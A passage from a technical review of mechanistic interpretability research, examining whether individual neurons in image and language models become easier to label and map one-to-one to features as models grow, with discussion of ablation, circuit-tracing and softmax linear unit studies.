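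An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates this in a compression network with at least as many neurons as features. The neurons can have positive or negative activations, and a penalty on the total size of the activations encourages the network to use few neurons per feature. The number of mixed neurons follows from a short calculation:

1. With *n* neurons, two given features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/*n*.
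2. Half the time, these two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron.
3. In the other half, the signs are opposite. A positive activation can then represent one feature and a negative activation the other, so nothing separates them.
4. There are about *d*²/2 pairs of *d* features, so about *d*²/(4*n*) neurons should end up with two features.

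Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons roughly agreed with this formula.

| Neurons for 256 features | Predicted mixed neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

With 256 features, the expected number of mixed neurons falls below one only when the network has about 16,000 neurons. A single mixed neuron breaks a perfect match between neurons and features, so ensuring such a match by adding neurons would take impractically many. But the share of neurons that are incidentally mixed falls quickly as the network grows, so incidental mixing is a weak objection to a list that only needs to be nearly complete.

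The experiment also made mixing unusually easy to preserve, because only one feature was active at a time and two features with opposite signs never cancelled out. If they sometimes occurred together, sharing a neuron would cause errors that training could reduce by separating them. One reader of the report predicted that mixing might then disappear. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that this was worth testing. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in ordinary training, although Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

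Incidental mixing, unlike mixing caused by a shortage, might be removable without changing the size of the network. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a mixed neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. Jermyn and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because changing only the learning rate or starting bias changed how many of their neurons were mixed.

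### What would refute the argument?

Making a network larger will not by itself give each feature it represents its own neuron if the data still contain more useful, sparse features than the network has neurons and training uses at least some of the added capacity for new features. If the number of such features is limited, a large enough network could give each one its own neuron, though training might not find that solution.

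In this form, the argument does not need premise 5, because a network with ten features per neuron violates the matching claim whether a smaller network had five or twenty. Premise 5 matters only for the further claim that neuron-by-neuron lists become less plausible as networks grow. The long tail and the growing number of weights per neuron make this further claim reasonable but do not establish it. If larger models mainly reduce interference between the same features, the further claim is false, even though their neurons are still shared.

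Researchers could test the conditional argument by training a series of models with more and more neurons on the same data, and counting the features in each by a method that does not start from the neurons. If the number of features levelled off and the number of neurons overtook it, the condition would no longer hold, so the argument would not apply to the largest models. This would not refute the argument. It would be refuted if the models kept learning new features and the data contained more useful features than the models had neurons, yet each feature they represented had its own neuron.

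In either case, the best evidence that a feature has its own neuron would be that ablating the neuron removes that feature and leaves the others intact. Jermyn and colleagues found something close to such neurons for nearly all of their invented features. A weaker result, that the number of features per neuron falls with network size but stays above one, would refute premise 5 but still leave a list of neurons incomplete.

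The hard part is counting the features, because those of a trained language model are usually unknown. Jermyn and colleagues knew how many features there were because they had made them.

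## Do neurons become easier to label as models grow?

The features of a trained model are hard to count, so researchers who compare models of different sizes usually measure how well a person or a program can tell what activates a neuron. Neurons should be easier to label in larger networks if those networks devote spare neurons to single features, and harder if they pack more features into each neuron. Even perfect labels would support only the response claim, that each neuron responds to one thing, not the matching claim.

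### Nine image classifiers

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give two good reasons to expect larger models to be easier to label. Models trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, and larger models can give more features a unit of their own. They tested this expectation on nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some models had the same architecture but different amounts of training data, about a million images in one case and 400 million in the other.

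For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images and picked the one they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would score 50%. Thirty people judged each of 767 units, about 85 units per model. The transformer units came from MLP layers, and most of the units in the convolutional networks were channels, which apply the same weights at every position in the image.

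All nine models scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

The 80% score came from a test that used the most extreme images in the whole dataset. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and performance dropped sharply. Participants could recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly without understanding its ordinary behaviour. The units that were easiest in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder one.

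### From nine models to 835

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would have cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the participants with a program that rates how similar two images look to people. The program compares each new image with the strongly activating examples and with the weakly activating ones. The more clearly these comparisons separate the two new images, the higher the program's estimate of the probability that a person would choose correctly.

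The program's scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human scores would allow. The program also predicted results for units that nobody had tested before. The 236 people who judged these units did much better on those it had rated easiest than on those it had rated hardest.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, and most of the difference between models came from their worst units, some of which scored close to chance.

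However, accuracy is not the same as size, and one result suggests the opposite. Layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network tended to score higher, as we would expect if extra neurons reduce sharing. But width may correlate with other properties, such as a layer's depth, so this doesn't show that widening a whole network would help.

The lower scores could also arise without sharing, because a neuron's task may be hard to recognise from nine pictures if it is complex, even if the neuron has only one. One network's score jumped to about 0.93 after its first pass through the training data, then declined as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network began with simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaced them with more complex ones.

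*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used different automated measures and got a different ranking, in which the less interpretable models were usually vision transformers or smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. Whether better vision models have clearer units therefore seems to depend on how one measures clarity.

### Passing the test without understanding the unit

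The two-image test also has a flaw that makes its scores hard to compare between models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it on two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. Participants can learn almost nothing from these images about what activates the unit, so they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the transformer ViT-B/32. Participants can succeed by elimination, because the weakly activating examples show what the unit does not respond to.

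In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is only 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its own, so the ranking reverses. The automated score probably has the same problem, since it is based on the same task. It gave even an untrained network a score above chance.

Colin and colleagues designed a test that participants couldn't pass by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants studied examples of a feature, then either clicked where they expected it in a new image or described it in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than individual neurons. These are models trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, features from a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Features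 from four newer models of similar size, trained on captions or on images alone, scored between 71 and 80.

These five models differ mainly in how they were trained. The only size comparison is between the transformer that scored 86 on this task and a smaller version that scored 80, but people's descriptions fitted the features of both equally well. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and clearer dictionary directions do not imply clearer neurons. The study does suggest that the training method can matter at least as much as size.

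### The French neuron

Language models allow cleaner comparisons because some developers release families of models trained on the same text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. It used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most *k* neurons, and varied *k* from 256 down to 1 for more than 100 features. If one neuron predicts a feature as well as 256 do, the feature may have a neuron of its own.

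On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the trend varied with the kind of feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those of parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some very simple features of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues think that larger models learn rarer features, some of which get dedicated neurons, and also split broad features into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for capital letters would need several neurons in the larger model, but each would have a clearer task than the small model's single neuron.

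The best candidates for dedicated neurons were in the middle layers and responded to the general context. One neuron in the model with a billion weights was active on the word "return" in Go, a programming language, but not in other languages. Others responded to French. Ablating a French neuron (fixing its activation at zero) raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, while the loss on other languages barely changed.

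Removing the French neuron had a 40 times smaller effect in the largest model than in the smallest. The difference in model size could explain this. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so a single neuron is a 43 times smaller part of the network. The larger model depends less on its French neuron, perhaps because many others also help it to predict French, but that doesn't mean the neuron responds to more things.

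Neurons in the early layers were much less specialized. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security". They found many that almost perfectly distinguished "social security" from other word pairs containing "social" or "security". On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of them identified "social security" nearly perfectly, much as the hand-built networks that compute ANDs combine the outputs of shared neurons. The sizes of the weights and biases suggest that this kind of sharing is most common in the first quarter of the layers.

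### Do larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated the French ablation at three sizes and proposed a bold hypothesis: larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. To find such neurons without labelled data, they gave each activation *z* the score

*φ* = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²,

where *z̄* is the neuron's average activation and *S*² is its variance. The score is high when an activation is far from the neuron's usual value.

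This score measures how unusual an activation is, not what it means. Suppose a neuron outputs the same positive number on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. It scores 99 whenever it is active, whether those inputs are all about chess or a mixture of chess, car repair and Norwegian poetry.

In a follow-up study, *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), Wang, Di and colleagues made the test more informative by adding labelled texts. They picked 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, again ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each neuron, they found the category of text, such as a language, in which its average score was highest. They then compared the neuron's scores in that category with its scores on all texts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Both this statistic and the average score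 in the best category fell as the models grew.

This does not establish that the neurons became less monosemantic. Suppose, for example, that the texts are in nine equally common languages and each neuron is either fully on or off.

| The neuron is active on | Average score in its best category | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| all French texts | 8 | 0.89 |
| all French and all German texts | 3.5 | 0.78 |
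| French texts about fishing (a tenth of the French texts) | 8.9 | 0.09 |
| texts about fishing, equally often in every language | 1 | 0 |

The neuron for fishing in any language has one clear task, yet it scores lower on both measures than the neuron that responds to two languages. The neuron for French texts about fishing has an even narrower task, and its statistic is close to zero. These measures can fall if larger models split broad features or learn new ones that cut across the categories, even if every neuron remains monosemantic. They would also fall if neurons took on more unrelated features. Wang and colleagues did show that a typical neuron in a larger Pythia model is less closely tied to a few broad categories of text.

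Their other evidence has the same weakness. They trained networks with methods that suppress high-scoring neurons and reported good results on several tasks. But because these methods choose neurons by that score, they can't distinguish monosemantic neurons from those that merely fire rarely and strongly.

### Dead neurons and word detectors

The largest models in these comparisons belong to Meta's OPT family. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses the ReLU, so a neuron's output is exactly zero unless the neuron is active. They recorded only whether each neuron was active.

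In the first half of the network, larger models had more neurons that responded to very few different tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, which together covered more than 10,000 tokens. Detectors in different layers mostly covered different words. Voita and colleagues found the same trend with model size for phrases of two and three tokens.

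This is the best evidence that growth produces neurons that are easy to label. Voita and colleagues give an explanation similar to the capacity argument. Early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, which are few enough that a wide enough layer can have a neuron for many of them. Later layers deal with more abstract meanings, which are too numerous for that. Still, the strict token detectors make up only about 0.2% of OPT-66B's roughly 2.4 million neurons.

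A neuron with a clear label, such as "responds to 'weather'", can also have multiple effects that the label doesn't describe. When one of these detectors is active, it promotes words that are likely to come next. More than 80% of them also push the model's internal vector away from the token they detect, apparently to remove information that the model no longer needs.

Many other neurons in the early layers seemed to do nothing. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons stayed inactive throughout a test on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Networks could still be sharing neurons because they have too few. The second half of the network had no inactive neurons, and spare neurons in an early layer can't make up for a shortage in a later one. Some of the inactive neurons may also respond only to very rare things. A neuron that responds to something appearing once in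 100 million tokens would have about an 80% chance of staying inactive throughout such a test.

Some neurons were harder to label in larger models. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in one layer each responded to certain ranges of positions in the text, regardless of the words. Together they covered every position, and none was redundant. Larger models tracked position less explicitly.

### Why a convincing label can be wrong

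Researchers usually label a neuron by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly and inferring that it detects whatever those inputs have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this inference on BERT, an early language model from Google. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how the sentences were chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that scored highest on one dimension of the model's final vector, some contained those that scored highest along a random direction, and some contained random sentences.

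| Type of set | Number of sets | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for one dimension | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked just as meaningful as the model's own dimensions because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic or a form.

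The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for dimension 221 were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with dates, and those from novels matched neither pattern. Across four sources, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per dimension.

The dimensions that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons belong to the vector that BERT's layers pass along, not to the larger set of values inside an MLP layer. We have less reason to expect that vector's axes to be special, so we can't conclude much from the result about whether MLP neurons are meaningful. But the result shows that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron is meaningful, unless random directions produce less coherent sets. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with sparse autoencoders.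 Some autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

Searching more text does not necessarily make a neuron easier to label. In a sample of 300 million tokens, one of the early neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied responded to many unrelated phrases. When they searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would have labelled the neuron with confidence and missed most of what it responds to.

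Good scores on a test set can be misleading too. Another neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of research paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings. The score was still high because the test compared titles with randomly chosen text, where headings are too rare to affect the result.

If larger models learn rarer features, a test that uses the same amount of text for every model will miss more of what the larger models' neurons respond to. The test could then make those neurons look more monosemantic than they are.

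### Several labels for one neuron

Most of the labels that OpenAI generated for GPT-2 XL scored poorly, and one possible reason is that each neuron had only one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let each neuron have several. Their system is a team of language-model agents that work in steps:

1. One agent looks at texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes down every plausible explanation.
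2. Another breaks these explanations into simple conditions.
3. A third groups similar conditions, so that each group stands for one meaning.
4. A fourth rewrites the description of each meaning several times, checking how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new text.

They tried it on neurons from four layers in each of three models:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
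|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

The largest of the three models has about twice as many meanings per neuron as the others, and its neurons are the hardest to predict. But the models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. Qwen3 4B has roughly 1.5 times as many weights as Gemma 2 2B but about the same number of meanings per neuron. The counts also depend on how finely the system groups its conditions and on the texts it starts from, which are only those with high activations. We would need to compare models of different sizes from one family to learn how size affects labeling.

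With about five meanings each, the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would need more than two million descriptions. Those descriptions would still be rough, because even a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

### How far the trends reach

The results for language models conflict less than they seem to, because a larger model can gain thousands of word detectors and a few clear context neurons even as a randomly chosen neuron becomes harder to match with any broad category. Voita and colleagues counted the clearest cases, while Wang and colleagues sampled typical neurons. Typical neurons matter more for a list meant to cover every neuron, and the evidence on them gives no reason to expect labeling to get easier as models grow. It doesn't firmly show that labeling gets harder either, because the scores that fell with size may have fallen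 for reasons other than neurons being shared among tasks.

All of these models are small by current standards. The nine image classifiers had at most 89 million weights, though researchers had already trained a vision transformer with 22 billion. Llama 3.1 405B has about 59 times as many weights and about 13 times as many neurons as the largest Pythia model in these studies. Compared with OPT-66B, it has six times as many weights but fewer than three times as many neurons.

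We can't assume the trends continue across that gap. In the OPT family, models with at least 13 billion weights had many token detectors from the first layer, unlike smaller ones. The Pythia comparisons stop at 6.9 billion weights, so they could not have revealed a similar change at that size. Larger models in both families also have more layers and more weights per neuron, so even comparisons within a family do not isolate the effect of having more neurons.

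## Can single neurons still explain what a large model does?

A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons that nobody can label well and still rely on only a few of them for any one behaviour. If so, neurons might be useful for explaining what the model does even without a complete list of their tasks. Researchers can't determine this from labels, so they have to test what neurons do by changing their activations.

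### Removing neurons one at a time

If selective neurons do the important work, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is its average activation for the class that activates it most and *b* is its average for all the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that is equally active for every class scores 0. They then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network became.

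Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. They also found that, as units were removed, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned real patterns.

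But overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found this pattern when single units were ablated in the classifier AlexNet. For more than half of the units in one layer, ablating the unit cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10%, and the largest drop was 50%. With 1,000 equally common classes, a drop of 50 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

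Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, saw two further problems with removing single units. If several units do the same job, removing one does little harm, so an important job can look unimportant. Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised class selectivity.

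Penalising selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another, the penalty cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% drop in accuracy. Selectivity in the penalised networks had not simply shifted from single units to other directions in activation space. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concluded that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring", although *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it matters for learning early in training.

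These experiments are good evidence that a network's hidden units don't need to represent its output classes, but weaker evidence about units with other tasks. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network is equally active for all six animal classes and inactive for the four vehicle classes. That unit detects animals perfectly, but its class selectivity is only 0.29.

### Finding the neurons behind one behaviour

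Circuit tracing looks for the units that matter for a particular behaviour. Many researchers assumed that neurons were poor units for this. Marks, Rager and colleagues argued in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that circuits made of neurons or attention heads are polysemantic and hard to interpret, so they built theirs from the directions learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Arora and colleagues then tested neurons again on the same benchmark.

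The benchmark tests subject-verb agreement. For example, a model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". The method has four steps:

1. Define a measure of the behaviour. Here it is the score the model gives to the correct verb form minus the score it gives to the wrong one.
2. Estimate each neuron's contribution. Run the model on the sentence and on a version with the opposite number ("The secretary near the cars"). Multiply the difference in the neuron's activation by the rate at which the measure responds to that activation, and average over 300 such pairs.
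3. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions as the circuit.
4. Replace the activations of all other neurons with their averages, and measure the behaviour on 40 new pairs. Then do the reverse, replacing the circuit and leaving the other neurons alone.

If *m* is the measure after one of these replacements, *M* its value in the intact model and *m*₀ its value when every neuron has its average activation, the result is

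(*m* − *m*₀) / (*M* − *m*₀).

This ratio is called faithfulness when it is measured on the circuit alone, and it should be close to 1. It is called completeness when it is measured on the model without the circuit and, despite the name, should then be close to 0. Suppose the intact model favours the correct verb by 4 points and the fully averaged model by 0. If the circuit alone favours it by 3.6 points and the model without the circuit by 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

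Two changes made neurons look much better as units for building circuits than they had in earlier work. The first was to use the neurons' own activations. Previous comparisons had treated the output of an MLP layer as its "neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, that output is a vector of 4,096 numbers, each of which mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer, and its axes have no special status. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, with similar faithfulness and completeness.

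The second change improved the estimate in step 2. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the rate of response over several points between the two inputs and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP), which treats each nonlinear part of the model as a multiplier fixed at its value for the given input. With these multipliers fixed, the model is linear, and the estimate needs only one backward pass. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as SAE circuits of the same size.

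The count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. "The secretaries near the cars" has five words, so at one token per word there are about 2.3 million units, and the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Circuits in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, also shrank substantially when built from activations instead of outputs, some by about a hundredfold.

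This is strong evidence that neurons can form small circuits, but small circuits are not always easy to understand. One neuron in the agreement circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task. Another has the automatic label "presence of the token 'podem'", which is Portuguese for "they can". In its strongest examples, it activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The label omits the negative activations, which are the ones that matter for English sentences. The circuit also covers only the MLP layers' part of the computation, because attention keeps running throughout the test.

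### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In subject-verb agreement, the model chooses between two forms of a verb. Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas is more interesting, because the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down "Texas".

Arora and colleagues traced back from the model's five highest-scoring next tokens and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of their total score. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked the 23 with the most meaningful labels. The 23 included the groups described earlier (Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin"), along with six neurons for "capital", six for "state" and two for Dallas. The group names simplify the labels. One of the two Dallas neurons is mainly about Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is about words ending in "un".

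They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. But they chose the multiplier separately for each group, and multiplying an activation by −4 can push it far outside its normal range, so the results are better evidence of what a group can do than of what it normally does.

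The test of the single "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it only scaled the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. This could switch most of the 50 answers from the capital to the state, which shows that one neuron can have a large and understandable effect on a model with 459,000 of them.

The circuit also leaves out neurons that matter. Besides setting aside 234 of the 257, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons from the start because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions in the text. In another experiment, where the model had to infer a user's gender, seven of the 12 each contributed between 3% and 14% of the total score on average. Their labels are "N.A." Leaving them out is reasonable when the aim is to find what is specific to state capitals. But a list of every neuron's task would have to include them, and describing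 them as "always on" would tell us little about what they do.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Researchers who pick neurons by their labels can easily find the explanation they expect. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-picking with an automatic procedure. For each neuron in a circuit, it calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. It then averages the similarities between neurons over many prompts and groups neurons that are similar in both respects. The number of groups is fixed, and was 64 for the state capitals.

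One language model then proposes descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. Another uses each description to predict the actual contributions, and the procedure keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On eight groups assembled by hand, the automatic descriptions of inputs were about as good as an expert's (average correlation 0.77 against 0.78), and the automatic descriptions of outputs were better (0.81 against 0.65).

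In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Labels based on the word at which a neuron is active can therefore miss much of what drives it.

On the Dallas question, the automatic groups recovered the main steps of the earlier circuit. Ablating each group in turn gave results such as these:

| Group ablated | Most likely answers |
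|---|---|
| none | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| "Hawaii Hilo" | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.6% |

As with the last group, ablating most groups changed almost nothing. The first group had the same function elsewhere. When the right answer was Sacramento, ablating that group made the model answer "California" with a probability of 87.1%. This largely addresses the concern about hand-picked labels, at least for the steps with large effects.

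Arora and colleagues also applied the procedure to a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about medication. With the model intact, 28% of answers were harmful. Ablating a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, though it also made more of the answers incoherent. Ablating a different group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", reduced harmful answers to zero. The neurons in this second group seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general, and their label mentioned medication because the procedure had been run on them only with prompts about pills.

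### From one prompt to many

We should expect small circuits even if each neuron is shared by many tasks. The layer described earlier has 10,000 neurons and computes the AND of every pair of 1,000 features. When exactly two features are present, only about 25 neurons are active, so tracing the AND of those two features would produce a tiny circuit with perfect faithfulness and completeness. But each of those 25 neurons also helps compute more than 1,200 other ANDs. We therefore can't tell from the size of a circuit on one input whether each of its neurons has only one task, and researchers have to compare circuits across inputs.

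In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified a circuit of neurons for each example of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights. Performance on a task fell far more when they ablated that task's neurons than when they ablated another task's. But the circuits for different examples of the same task contained mostly different neurons. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other circuits for that task.

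That figure probably makes neurons look less consistent than they are. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of neurons for each example. That is more than 20,000 neurons, over a hundred times as many as in the agreement circuit, and many may contribute so little that chance decides which ones are included. The disagreement between RelP and a version of integrated gradients is more worrying. Only 16% of the neurons that either method selected for a task were selected by both.

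A search for neurons that repeatedly work together gave more encouraging results. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identified the five most influential neurons in nearly every layer of Llama 3.1 8B for each of ten million prompts. The researchers linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, divided them into groups, and tested the groups on new prompts. This produced thousands of candidate groups without anyone deciding in advance what to look for.

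One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Ablating the six changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating them changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average. Shilov and colleagues then ablated almost all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping only the six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. The probability changed by only 0.08. Three of those four are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues had excluded.

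Ablating any one of the six neurons did almost nothing, because the others made up for it. Leavitt and Morcos had warned about this redundancy. An experiment that removed one neuron at a time would have missed the whole group, so the group is the useful unit here. The redundancy also counts against the matching claim, which requires that no two neurons have the same job.

Such groups explain only a small part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer. On 3.3%, a group could do so for at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. These figures may be low partly because the search covered only the most influential neurons and tested them only at the last token of a prompt. Each time the method divides the neurons, it also places each one in at most one group, so a single division can't show that a neuron belongs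 to two.

### A neuron's role and its task

A neuron's role is the difference it makes to one behaviour. Its task, if it has one, must cover its roles in every behaviour it contributes to. A circuit shows us neurons' roles, but working out a neuron's task from its roles is only sometimes easy.

The label for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct describes years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts on American presidents. When Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems, this neuron contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 7. The label did not predict this role, but a better label might have. Both years end in 7 and the neuron is active just before the last digit, so its task could be to make the model more likely to output "7".

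Another neuron, number 936 in layer 30, is harder to explain. In the addition problems, it worked slightly against the likely answers, most strongly when the sum ended in 1. When the model had to give the opposite of a word in one of nine languages, the neuron's contribution perfectly separated the English prompts from the rest. Its labels mention phrases that begin with "here are" and numerical patterns such as product codes. A single description may cover all of this, but nobody has found one. Listing the roles would not solve the problem, because any neuron's task could be described completely that way.

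A neuron can take part in many behaviours without being polysemantic. If each behaviour needed 200 neurons of its own, Llama 3.1 8B would have room for only about 2,300 behaviours, so some reuse is inevitable. A neuron that detects plural nouns could help with agreement, translation and counting while doing the same thing each time. To distinguish such a neuron from one with several unrelated tasks, researchers would need to ablate it across a wide range of text and check whether one description predicts when it matters and what it changes. To explain why the model answered "Austin", they only need to know the neuron's role in producing that answer, and for that purpose neurons can work about as well as SAE directions.

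## Can a network be trained so that each neuron has one job, and what does it cost?

Working out every task of every neuron in a trained model may be impossible, so some researchers have tried to train networks whose neurons each have one job. Nobody has yet done this for every neuron in a language model. The closest result is a toy network in which Jermyn and colleagues found a dedicated neuron for nearly all of 512 invented features. In language models, these attempts have made some neurons easier to interpret, but they have often reduced accuracy or required more computing power. The most detailed successes are in very small models.

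### Making neurons compete

In an ordinary MLP layer, nothing in the nonlinear function stops many weakly active neurons from representing a feature together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this a few months before they published their toy models. They replaced the usual function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete. It multiplies each neuron's total, *x*ᵢ, by a share that depends on all the others:

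SoLU(*x*ᵢ) = *x*ᵢ × *e*^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*x*ⱼ).

The shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a much larger total than the rest keeps nearly all of its value, while neurons with similar totals reduce one another's values.

| Totals of four neurons | After the softmax linear unit |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |

The first two patterns are vectors of equal length, but the function barely changes the first and shrinks the second to a quarter of its length.

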